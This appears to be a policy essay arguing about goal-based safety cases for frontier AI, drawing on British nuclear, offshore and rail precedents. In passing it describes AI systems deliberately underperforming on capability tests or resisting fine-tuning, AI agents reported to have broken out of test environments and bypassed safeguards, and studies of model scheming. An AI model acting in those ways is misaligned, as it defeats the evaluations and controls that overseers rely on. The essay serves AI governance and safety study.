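# The case for goal-based safety cases in frontier AI regulation

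## What a safety case is and what goal-based regulation asks of developers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in its operational context, meaning the conditions of access, use and safeguards under which the argument is meant to hold. Operators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways write safety cases for their regulators. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965. Since 2024, governance researchers, safety engineers and government scientists have proposed safety cases for frontier AI (general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones).

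Under goal-based regulation, the state sets the outcome a firm must reach, and the firm chooses how to reach it and must justify that choice. The safety case is the firm's justification. A company can write safety cases that no law requires, and a legislature can set goals without demanding a written argument. Advocates mostly want the two together, and mostly for catastrophic risks, meaning deaths or damage on a very large scale caused by misuse or by a system escaping its developer's control.

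### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Its definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence.

The scope describes the system and its setting, including how the developer trained the model, which safeguards surround it, and who can access it and how. It also states how long the safety case stays valid and which changes would require the developer to revise it. The scope tends to be very wide for a frontier system. People use a general-purpose chatbot for almost anything, so the developer cannot assess each possible misuse individually. As systems grow more capable, developers may have to write cases for particular applications instead of for general release.

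The objectives define what counts as safe enough. In one of the paper's illustrative objectives, the risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. An objective can also be comparative, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver. Some industries add a middle band in which the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test. Regulators typically set the objectives when the law requires a safety case. Early AI safety cases will probably use cruder objectives, such as a limit on some dangerous capability.

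The arguments break each objective into claims, which are statements that can be true or false, and explain why the claims together imply the objective. Evidence consists of the observable facts that support the claims, such as test results, mathematical models, formal proofs, expert judgement and records of company procedure. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also counts it as evidence when a well-motivated red team, a group whose job is to break a system's safeguards, fails to do so.

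In an invented example, a company wants to release Juniper, a general-purpose chatbot, to anyone who opens an account on its website. The company keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on its own servers and writes a safety case covering twelve months. The tree below covers only one danger.

- Claim 1. On these terms of release, Juniper does not raise the risk of a mass-casualty biological attack above the regulator's limit.
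  - Claim 1.1. The company's list of ways in which Juniper could help an attacker leaves out nothing important. Evidence: a threat study, with written comments from outside biologists.
  - Claim 1.2. Juniper cannot give useful help in any of the listed ways.
    - Claim 1.2.1. Juniper fails a set of harmless test tasks that stand in for such help, even after further training on worked answers. Evidence: an evaluation report.
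    - Claim 1.2.2. A system that fails the test tasks could not give the real help. Evidence: a study in which specialists compared the two.
  - Claim 1.3. Juniper will not gain the ability within twelve months. Evidence: a forecast of gains from better prompts and added software. Assumption: nobody steals the weights.

A reviewer can doubt the evidence for a claim, or accept all the lower claims but doubt that they establish the one above. A stated reason for either doubt is a defeater. For example, a tester's report that Juniper passes half the tasks when questioned in another language would be a defeater for Claim 1.2.1. An author in a hurry might leave out Claim 1.2.2, but without it the argument doesn't connect the test scores to weapons. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds a similar gap in a published AI template, which puts evidence directly under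 the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between.

Juniper's tree is also missing a step near the top, because the regulator's limit is a probability and none of the lower claims contains a number. The company would need further reasoning to get from "cannot help" to "less than one in ten million", or the regulator would have to accept a cruder objective.

### Test reports, checklists, system cards and safety frameworks

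Frontier developers already publish a lot about safety, but most of it falls short of a safety case. A test report on Juniper would contain only the scores behind Claim 1.2.1. A completed checklist would record that staff had filtered the training data, hired red-teamers and held a sign-off meeting, which suggests diligence but doesn't show how much risk remains. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe it and report its evaluations, comes closer. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already contain an implicit argument for safety, and that a first safety case could simply be that argument written out.

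A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its frontier models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements they share include conditions for halting development or deployment and the timing of evaluations. OpenAI (2026) published another such framework in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with Californian and European requirements. A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. In a safety case, the developer must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, not just show that staff followed it.

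### Who writes, who reviews, who decides

The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker then makes a decision, such as whether to start a training run or release a model. Inside a company, a dedicated team might write the case, a separate team review it, and senior management decide. In a regulatory scheme, the regulator may both review the case and make the decision.

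Everyone involved presumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. This presumption matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose that Juniper's testers run out of time and never find out how it performs after further training. If the authorities can stop a release only once they have found a danger, the company can release Juniper. A safety case requirement would prevent the release, because nobody has supported Claim 1.2.1.

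A law can name an outcome without making deployment depend on an argument for safety. Anthropic took a draft federal bill to American lawmakers in October 2026. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their models and share the findings. It would also let the government block a model that is found to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. On that description, the government would need a finding of danger to block a model, and could not block it just because the developer hadn't shown it was safe.

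Work on a safety case continues after release. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, tie each case to a "deployment window" that the developer can extend only through reassessment, and they want regulators to revoke a certificate when new evidence undermines it. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law at the University of York, object that a case focused on deployment starts too late. Aerospace engineers trust an engine because of decisions they made throughout its design, and only partly because test planes have not crashed. Buhl and colleagues also use deployment as their main example, but on timing they are closer to Feakins than to Clymer, since they advise developers to sketch the case while planning a training run.

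### Goals, rules and processes

Hotel fire safety illustrates three ways to regulate. A prescriptive rule requires a specific measure, such as a smoke alarm in every bedroom. A process requirement makes the owner carry out an activity, such as holding a fire drill twice a year and keeping a log. A goal-based rule requires a result, such as guests being able to get out before smoke blocks the stairs, and the owner must show the inspector why they would.

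An owner can meet the process requirement by keeping a log of fire drills, even if half the guests stayed in bed during them. He can also meet the prescriptive rule by installing the required alarms in a converted windmill whose single staircase makes them nearly useless. The goal-based rule covers the windmill as well, but it is harder to enforce because the inspector must judge an argument about smoke and staircases instead of just counting alarms.

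All of these have counterparts in current AI policy. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed, among other things, a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. That would be a prescriptive rule, and an official could check compliance by counting the days. Much of the state law described in Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* consists of disclosure and process duties. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a Californian expert panel has since recommended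 shortening the reporting window from 15 days to 48 hours. A developer could file every incident report on time without showing that the risk from its model was acceptable.

Few advocates want regulation based on goals alone. Buhl and colleagues would keep specific rules for risks that experts understand well. They also suggest that regulators use safety cases at the frontier to learn what works, then turn the lessons into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. Clymer and colleagues want to convert guidelines for safety cases into "hard standards" as far as possible. In their example, a system is probably safe if it cannot copy itself and survive on the internet, or if its weights are secure and its actions on the server are well monitored. A regulator could enforce each of those conditions separately. Feakins and colleagues reply that hard standards are static, and that flexibility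 was the reason for having safety cases. This objection is strong against hard standards for the newest systems, but much weaker against the scheme in Buhl's paper, where the rules harden only after reviewers have gained experience with systems of that capability.

### The kinds of argument a developer can make

A goal-based regulator lets the developer choose how to argue that its system is safe. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrate them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, because he is in jail, because he does not steal, or because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety.

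The infant corresponds to an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the system is safe enough because it cannot cause the harm in question. The jail corresponds to a control argument. The developer concedes that the system might do harm if left free, but shows that monitoring, isolation or other restrictions prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer must show that a capable system will keep acting as intended, even on rare inputs and in settings unlike the tests, and that it is not merely behaving well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. In a deference argument, a credible AI adviser takes the place of the security chief. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as their systems become more powerful.

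Inability arguments are the best developed. The standard version has six premises.

1. A red team has identified the strategies by which users, or the system itself, could cause the harm if the developer removed all restrictions.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, safe substitutes for the dangerous ones, such that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further to perform them.
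4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever relevant ability the system has.
5. The system will stay incapable throughout the deployment window, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is sufficiently competitive with real users, and with the system, at finding strategies.

The proxy tasks can be quite simple. For the danger that a system might survive on the internet and accumulate money, the paper's example is using a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For bioweapons, the example is scoring above 50% on a set of related questions.

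Proving that a system lacks a capability is harder than proving that it has one, which takes only a demonstration. A system may fail a test only because the testers wrote poor prompts, and a more advanced system might deliberately underperform. The third premise therefore involves fine-tuning, in which the red-teamers carry out the tasks themselves and train the system on their demonstrations. If the system still fails, that is evidence that it lacks the capability. The strength of this evidence depends on the fourth premise, for which the paper lists several problems. The demonstrations may be too few or too uniform, the training may go wrong for technical reasons, the system may be able to do the task in a way that nobody demonstrated, and a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training. According to the paper, the assumptions behind the method are poorly understood.

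The fifth and sixth premises concern what the testers have not seen. Users may find better "scaffolding", software that people build around a model to get more out of it, and no red team will find the best scaffolding first. Clymer and colleagues propose a margin of safety. The developer tests the system on easier versions of the dangerous task, and if the system manages only the easiest, a moderate improvement after release should not make it dangerous.

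They rate such an argument's potential strength as high but its scalability as weak, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. In 2024 AISI wrote that arguments from capability evaluations were enough for existing models, which could not cause harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. But by November 2026 the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee were citing incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). A developer of such agents can hardly argue that they are unable to break into computer systems, though it might still argue that they are unable to cause other harms. For intrusions it needs a control or trustworthiness argument, and Buhl and colleagues found in 2024 that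 there were not yet well-established methods for supporting either.

### The advocates and the legal force they want

Safety cases have advocates in government, academia and industry. In 2024, AISI set out to become a hub for research on "sketches" of safety cases for future systems, working with two frontier developers and several research groups. It called safety cases an important but not the only part of a developer's approach to safety. The York engineers favour the method but think that AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the practice. Among developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written versions of the idea into their safety frameworks by 2024. OpenAI came later and with reservations. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, it called for developers to be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing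 any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

How the law should use a safety case is less settled. Under a disclosure requirement, Juniper's developer would send its case to the regulator and could release the chatbot the same day. If the case were evidence of compliance, the regulator would use it to judge whether the developer had met a legal duty to manage risk, perhaps only afterwards, in a negligence dispute. If the case were a condition of permission, the developer could not release the chatbot until the regulator had approved the case.

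Buhl and colleagues describe all of these uses without insisting on one. They present disclosure as a possible interim measure, during which regulators could practise reviewing cases before they have the power to stop a release. Clymer and colleagues discuss certification and revocation, which fit permission better. The British committee's recommendations also fit permission better, and it lists the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release" among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs want developers of designated high-risk systems to substantiate their safety claims and a new regulator to have the power to delay or prohibit deployment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic chief executive Amodei, puts risk assessment requirements first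 among five principles for legislation. Common Dreams reports that these assessments would come before training or internal deployment, and that the government could block models it deemed unsafe after independent testing. Both sets of proposals go well beyond disclosure, though neither is a full safety case regime.

### When safety cases are preferable to specific rules

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that safety cases are better than rules in general. They name six conditions that favour safety cases.

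| Condition | Why it favours safety cases |
|---|---|
| Rules are hard to specify | A regulator who writes rules anyway may lock in measures that are insufficient or unnecessary, and firms need a reason to invent better ones. |
| Rules are slow to change | Outdated safety practices stay in force. |
| Information asymmetry, the gap between what the developer knows about its system and what the regulator knows | The developer can identify adequate measures more efficiently. |
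| The activity poses high risk | A higher compliance cost is more likely to be worth paying. |
| The requirement covers few firms | The total cost stays low, and the regulator can review each case promptly and thoroughly. |
| The firms can bear the cost | Well-resourced developers can absorb both the expense and the legal uncertainty. |

On balance, they conclude that the frontier AI industry meets these conditions well enough to favour safety cases for judging when deployment poses unacceptable risk. But they call high risk only "possible", because experts disagree about it, and they do not know whether the number of frontier developers will stay small. They think two other considerations are relevant but favour neither rules nor safety cases. A regulator needs expertise both to write good rules and to review safety cases, so a shortage of it hurts both approaches. And a firm that wants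 to evade the purpose of the law can look for loopholes in a rule or try to persuade a reviewer to accept a weak case.

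## The nuclear, offshore and rail regimes that advocates take as models

Advocates usually start with other industries when they introduce safety cases to AI researchers. Buhl and colleagues point to nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles, and Clymer and colleagues point to six British industries. Feakins and colleagues think this precedent is the justification for the whole proposal. As they write the argument, safety-critical industries have used safety cases and offer techniques that developers can translate to frontier AI, so developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.

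That version only recommends a method to developers. An advocate who wants regulators to copy the British regimes needs stronger premises:

1. The regimes replaced detailed rules that had failed.
2. The regimes made their industries safer.
3. Frontier AI resembles those industries in the respects that matter.

The old rules had clearly failed only in the offshore industry, where much else had failed too. The evidence that safety improved consists mostly of opinion and modelling. Whether the comparison with frontier AI holds depends on which parts of safety-case practice one expects to carry over.

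### The nuclear site licence

A company that wants to build or run a nuclear plant in Britain needs a site licence. The regulator must approve a safety case before granting the licence, as Buhl and colleagues note. Each licence covers one company and one site, and its standard conditions require the company to review its safety case periodically. Making a safety case a condition of permission is the strongest of the legal uses that AI advocates discuss.

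Running a nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill, as Feakins and colleagues point out, so the operator has to argue in its safety case that the remaining risk is small enough. The duty holder, the party legally responsible for controlling the risk, decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it.

The nuclear regime gives little support to the idea that safety cases replaced failed rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to follow set design rules, and accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach. The nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, at the start of that period. Civil nuclear power in Britain was then less than ten years old, so there were probably few established rules to replace.

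### Robens and goal-setting law

The general British case against detailed rules comes from a committee under Lord Robens, which reported on health and safety at work in 1972. It found nine main groups of statutes supported by nearly 500 subordinate instruments, which Robens called "too much law of the wrong type". New rules were also slow to make, taking five years on average from first draft to finished regulation, and fifteen in one case, according to his figures in History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Reflections on Robens*. *Self-regulation and Health and Safety* records a further complaint that firms relied too much on the state's rules and too little on their own effort.

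Robens proposed a single framework of law under one national authority. The minister presenting the report to the Commons described "a more self-regulating system" run jointly by employers and workers (Hansard, 1972). The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act followed in 1974. It set goals for employers in the form of general duties, but it did not require ordinary employers to produce a safety case. Goal-based law and safety cases therefore have separate origins in Britain, and regulators combined them only for industries where one accident could kill many people.

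The old factory laws probably did protect workers. Sirrs (2015) cites official figures showing that the death rate among factory workers fell by about three quarters between 1901–10 and 1961–70, while detailed statutes were in force. Machinery, medicine and the kinds of work people did also changed over those decades, so the fall cannot all be attributed to the statutes. Still, Robens's complaint is better read as an objection to a body of law that had become too large and too slow to revise. Reform also had motives other than safety. Sirrs (2016), in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, describes how officials in the mid-1960s wanted mainly to tidy up the law, until worries about the economy and industrial relations helped turn the exercise into a reconsideration of the state's role.

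### What Lord Cullen found after Piper Alpha

The best evidence that rules had failed comes from the offshore oil industry. On 6 July 1988, one of two condensate pumps stopped on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the oil company Occidental. The night shift tried to restart the other pump, which was out of service for maintenance. They did not know that its pressure safety valve was missing, and the blank flange fitted in its place leaked. The explosion cut the main power and disabled the control room. The diesel fire pumps were in manual mode, which hindered the water supply, and scale would have blocked many of the sprinkler heads anyway. The fires killed 167 people, and 61 survived. Nobody made a systematic attempt to lead people out of the accommodation block.

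Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a 13-month inquiry and made 106 recommendations, which Vielvoye (1990) summarised for the oil trade. Cullen thought that many offshore regulations were too restrictive because they imposed solutions instead of objectives, and that they lagged behind the technology. The official guidance notes discouraged alternatives. He feared that operators would put compliance ahead of wider safety considerations and pass over sound innovations. He wanted the main regulations to set objectives and non-binding guidance to give the advice, though he thought some areas still needed detailed measures.

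Cullen was at least as critical of the inspectors. The Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988 and missed deficiencies he considered obvious. He called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". He blamed persistent undermanning and poor guidance, but also doubted that inspections of this type could ever test how well an operator managed safety. In the Commons debate (Hansard, 1990), the opposition's Frank Dobson asked the energy secretary, John Wakeham, to confirm that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations. Wakeham did not confirm this but said the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980.

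Occidental's managers were also blamed. The platform's permit-to-work system required staff to get written permission for a job, so that it would not clash with other work. Staff did not operate the system properly, but managers assumed it was working because nobody complained. The same system had failed in an earlier accident, for which a court had fined the company.

Piper Alpha therefore cannot show that detailed rules were at fault. The failure closest to the leak was that people had stopped following a procedure, and a specific rule about that procedure might have prevented the disaster if somebody had enforced it. Cullen recommended such a rule, which would require every permit system to include locking off and tagging isolation valves. He also wanted lifeboats with room for 150% of the crew and smoke hoods that last at least ten minutes. The Independent's *Five years later they are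 still in peril on the sea* describes an industry that the oil majors had run "virtually on their own terms", which suggests that it was not overregulated. The disaster supports the narrower conclusion that inspectors who sample a platform's condition can miss its owner's poor safety management, so somebody has to examine the management as well.

### The offshore regime

The new law took effect on 31 May 1993. It required every fixed platform and mobile rig in British waters to have a safety case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had taken over offshore safety in 1991. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) sets out what the company had to demonstrate: that it had an adequate system for managing health and safety, and that it had reduced the risks to staff from major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable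 level or had planned measures to do so. From 30 November 1995, running an installation without an accepted safety case was illegal.

Cullen's treatment of pipelines shows how setting a goal differs from setting a rule. Gas from connected pipelines had fed the fire on Piper Alpha, and the industry expected him to demand seabed valves that could cut off the flow. He did not, but operators would have to show that they had made adequate provision against the hazards from their pipelines, with or without such valves.

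He also wanted every platform to have a temporary refuge, where people could shelter while managers assessed the emergency and prepared an evacuation. Suppose a platform has a refuge whose wall resists fire for 60 minutes. The operator works out that the gas left in the nearest pipeline would burn for 90 minutes, and that launching all the boats would take 70. The argument fails because the wall would give way before the last boat left, even though the platform would comply with a rule requiring a 60-minute wall. The operator could fit a stronger wall, cut off the gas with a seabed valve, or find a faster way to get people off. Any of these might satisfy HSE if the operator can support the new figures.

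Piper Alpha already had safety policies and procedures, so a document alone would not have helped. A safety case could have described the permit-to-work system in reassuring detail while staff ignored it. Cullen therefore wanted operators to audit their own safety management, and the regulator to review those audits, carry out more where necessary and keep inspecting. An AI regime modelled on the offshore one would need these audits and inspections as well as the written argument.

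Prescriptive rules also remained alongside the new goals. Mansfield (1992) expected goal-setting regulations to "supplement" the older prescriptive ones. By March 1996, according to Hansard (1996), the government had made four sets of new offshore regulations. One set, on fire, explosion and emergency response, came with an approved code of practice, and managers told HSE's researchers that it made them fear a return to prescription. The offshore precedent is therefore a mixture of goals and rules, which is close to what Buhl and colleagues propose for AI.

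The offshore industry got a new regulator as well as a new law, so any improvement in safety could have come from either. Scott and Bunn (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, attribute the change of regulator to a conflict of interest, since the Department of Energy was also responsible for developing oil and gas. But Wakeham told MPs in 1990 that Cullen had found no evidence of the department putting production before safety.

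### Why the railways gave up safety cases

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force on 28 February 1994, as the government was breaking up British Rail for privatisation. The regulations responded to a change in who ran the railway, not to a finding that the old rules had failed. Safety cases suited an industry in which separate companies were about to share the same tracks. A 2000 revision also required railway operators to comply with the safety case of Network Rail, which manages most of the track.

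The government abolished the scheme in 2006. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) gives two main reasons. A European directive required member states to use a common system of safety certificates, so that railway companies could operate across borders more easily. Ministers also took the opportunity to merge several sets of national regulations into one. A mainline train operator cannot run without a certificate, which shows that the safety authority has accepted its safety management system. Network Rail objected to losing the power that its safety case had given it over other companies. The department replied that the directive required everyone to cooperate as equals.

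So failure was not the reason the railways dropped safety cases. Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016) calls the new requirement "similar" to the one it replaced, while listing the changes as deregulatory. For safety-critical work, the new regulations relied more on goals than the old ones had. Since leaving the European Union, Britain has been free to bring railway safety cases back, but the current guide from ORR, the rail regulator, describes only minimal changes to what companies must do. Buhl and colleagues count rail operators among the firms that need an approved safety case, although Britain had replaced that regime 18 years before they wrote. Britain's railways show that a country can keep goal-based rules and still require the regulator's permission without asking for a full safety case.

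### Did the regimes make anyone safer?

HSE's 1995 evaluation is the most detailed evidence on the offshore regime. It draws on five studies, three by researchers at Aberdeen University, and none of the five counted accidents. HSE left accident statistics for a possible later study.

Managers at the 21 companies that the Aberdeen researchers surveyed generally believed that the regulations had improved their approach to safety. Nine companies said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. Of the 1,102 offshore workers surveyed, 72% said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident about how companies were handling risk, and fewer than 1% felt less confident. But more than a fifth thought that HSE wrote the safety cases, so some may have felt more confident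 because they mistakenly believed that the government had done the assessment.

HSE's own study looked at risk figures for 13 installations. Planned safety work would cut the expected number of deaths across all of them from four a year to 1.19, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement, and the other ten installations together accounted for a reduction of about half a death a year. The fall was calculated rather than observed. The figures came from the companies' own safety cases, HSE chose cases that contained enough numbers, and the lower total assumes that the companies would do the work they had promised. The study shows that companies writing safety cases found risks they thought they could reduce, but it cannot show whether they were right.

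Even a real fall in deaths would be hard to credit to safety cases. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reports that the operators' association expected its members to have spent £750 million on safety between the Piper Alpha disaster and the end of 1990, two years before the safety case regulations existed. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that operators had only ten seabed isolation systems before the disaster and added 57 after it. In 1989 the government also issued regulations on emergency shutdown valves for pipelines, prescriptive rules of the kind that goal-setting was supposed to replace. HSE acknowledged most of these difficulties. It also noted, in the safety case regime's favour, that companies knew from Cullen's inquiry what was coming and that some of them probably acted early because of it.

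Accident records would not settle the matter quickly, because so many of the deaths came from one night. According to Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, 400 people had died in the industry in 25 years, 167 of them on Piper Alpha. If the old regime would have produced one such disaster every 25 years on average, at random, and the new regime changed nothing, there would still be about a two in three chance of ten years without a disaster, and about a three in ten chance of 30 years without one. The chance would fall below one in twenty only after 75 years. Leaks are common enough to count over shorter periods, and Cullen asked the regulator to keep a database of them. But a fall in leaks would have the same competing explanations, from new equipment to a new inspectorate.

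The costs are easier to establish. The Aberdeen researchers estimated that the industry would spend between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion by the end of 1995 on measures connected with Cullen's report, including between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion specific to the safety case regulations. HSE's economists had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, but only £1.1 billion of this was for a lower risk of catastrophe. The rest was for the reduction in ordinary accidents that they expected from better management. AI advocates want safety cases mainly for catastrophic risks, so they are relying on the smaller part of the expected benefit, which nobody could check within a few years.

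The wider literature also contains little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, citing Habli and co-authors (2021). Ibrahim Habli is himself a supporter of the method and one of the York engineers behind *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Buhl and colleagues also cite Rinehart and co-authors (2017), who found that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, and they cite a 2012 review by the Health Foundation, a British health charity, as evidence that safety cases are recognised best practice in the UK. Critics such as the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson argue that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance. The usual British example is the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case.

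Practitioners' approval deserves some weight, because they see what changes when someone has to write an argument down. One manager told the Aberdeen researchers that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". HSE thought companies worked harder on their assessments because they knew a regulator would probe them, and it suspected this had at least as much effect as the changes it asked for directly. But approval is a poor basis for choosing between regimes. In the 2015 survey behind the Department for Transport's review, 71% of the 56 respondents agreed that the railway regulations, which had abolished safety cases, were working well.

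Advocates can fairly say that offshore safety probably improved and that safety cases probably contributed, but they cannot say how much. Nobody has shown that fixed rules, which their opponents favor, prevent rare disasters more effectively, and the same statistical problem would make that hard to show.

### Oil platforms and chatbots

Frontier AI shares some features with these industries, including few firms, information asymmetry and the possibility of rare but very severe accidents. On one standard definition, a system is safety-critical if its failure could cause death, significant property damage or environmental harm. Feakins and colleagues accept that frontier AI fits this definition in some settings.

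Frontier AI differs from these industries in the evidence available to support a safety case's claims. Drilling companies complained to HSE that they had to write separate safety cases for rigs of identical design. A frontier developer's next model, by contrast, may behave quite differently from its last one, so the evidence it collected last year may no longer apply. Juniper, the invented chatbot from the previous section, has no closely similar models with twenty years of service to draw evidence from.

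The offshore operator can also rely on physics. Engineers can calculate how fast gas escapes from a hole of a given size, and they can test a sample of the refuge wall in a furnace. Juniper's developer has no comparable theory for predicting which abilities another round of training will bring out. Formal methods prove mathematically that software meets a specification, but Feakins and colleagues expect them to work poorly on large neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that they are practical even for much simpler software. Even so, some offshore managers told the Aberdeen researchers that they doubted their own risk assessments' headline estimates of lives lost.

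Operators in the older industries can also draw on a record of failures. Valves fail often enough for an operator to estimate how often they will fail next year. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for chatbots that help to plan a biological attack. The break-outs by AI agents that British MPs cited are the beginnings of a record, but data on intrusions are little help in estimating the frequency of mass deaths.

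Finally, an oil platform stays in one place, and its operator knows how many people are on board and which pipelines reach it. Juniper's developer will not know who opens an account or what they ask for. A thief who copied the weights could also run the model without any safeguards, outside the operational context that the safety case assumed.

None of these differences by itself rules out safety cases for frontier AI. Safety cases have spread to autonomous vehicles, healthcare, high-rise buildings and defence software, even though software failures don't follow physical laws as a gas leak does. But together the differences create a problem for one of the advocates' arguments. Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to rules partly because frontier systems are new, change quickly, serve many purposes and are poorly understood. These are equally good reasons to expect a regulator to write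 bad rules and a developer to write a weak safety case. The offshore regulator could not foresee the best design for every platform, but the operator could assess the design it had chosen. It is uncertain whether anyone can do the same for a frontier AI system.

### What the safety engineers would put back

Feakins and colleagues raise a different objection. They think the precedent could support safety cases for AI, but only if AI researchers borrow the actual practice. If none of the established techniques carries over, they argue, the history of safety cases becomes irrelevant, and researchers should find another name for presenting evidence about a system when they deploy it. They put most weight on two omissions already described: attention to the system's whole life and reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. A third omission, hazard analysis, needs more explanation.

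A safety engineer starts by listing hazards, or potential sources of harm. She tries to eliminate each one, reduces the likelihood or severity of those she cannot eliminate, and records the remaining risk and who accepted it. AI authors tend to start later in this process, with a short list of dangerous capabilities and a threshold for what counts as catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues set that threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a subtly wrong goal that a model has learned becomes a hazard only when the likely damage reaches billions of dollars. An engineer would enter it in the hazard log as soon as she noticed it, because the same fault can cause a small accident first and a large one later.

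Their treatment of weapons knowledge illustrates the procedure. A model can help with chemical or biological weapons partly because its training data contain the relevant science, and elimination fails because the data are too vast for the developer to remove all of that science. The developer can next train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer also adds guardrails and trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named person in the company must then accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as a model that flatters its users more. The company then has a record of what it did at each stage and why it stopped there. The argument tree for Juniper in the previous section had nowhere to include most of this, because it started from a finished model.

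Feakins and colleagues also dispute a suggestion by Hilton and co-authors, who wrote on open problems with AI safety cases, that arguments from a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a safe organisation matters more as systems become more capable. The Piper Alpha disaster supports their view, because the platform's staff ignored their written procedures. A developer with impressive safeguards on paper could ignore them too.

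This correction is convincing as an account of what safety engineers do, but it does less to support the argument from precedent. The techniques that Feakins and colleagues want to restore come from the same regimes whose effects nobody has managed to isolate, and they concede that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for frontier AI. One of their own examples shows the difficulty. They cite work by OpenAI and the research group Apollo as an implicit argument that training can reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Those percentages describe behaviour in tests, and nobody knows how to convert them into expected deaths per year, as an offshore operator can do with a valve's failure rate.

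Advocates can answer that they want to borrow the method of argument and the presumption that a system is unsafe, not the failure data. On this view, developers may assess the risk with whatever techniques suit the system. There is some precedent for moving the method to a new setting. Regulations of 1984 already required major onshore chemical sites to produce safety cases, and Cullen examined those regulations before recommending safety cases for offshore platforms, where people cannot walk away from a fire.

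This is a good answer to the complaint that AI lacks accident records, because missing data then leave a claim unsupported, which counts against release. But the offshore regime combined arguments with failure data, audits, inspectors and the power to shut a platform down, so its record is little evidence of what arguments would achieve without the data. A regulator who held Juniper to a numerical limit and insisted on the kind of support an offshore operator can give would have to refuse permission. If the regulator instead accepted a cruder objective, such as that Juniper fail a set of test tasks, Juniper might meet it, but its developer would have shown much less than the operator of an oil platform has to show.

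## Making a developer's safety reasoning explicit and open to challenge

Advocates who want to borrow the older industries' method of argument without those industries' failure data think the method is useful on its own, mainly because writing an argument out exposes its flaws. Buhl and colleagues add that a written argument shows how the conclusion changes when the evidence changes, and helps people find exactly where they disagree. They expect exposing flaws to matter especially for frontier AI, where risk assessment is new and likely to contain errors.

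The argument has three premises:

1. A safety case makes the developer write down the steps from the evidence to the conclusion.
2. Once the steps are on paper, a critic can attack any of them.
3. Critics will attack the weak ones, and the developer will have to answer before anyone makes the decision.

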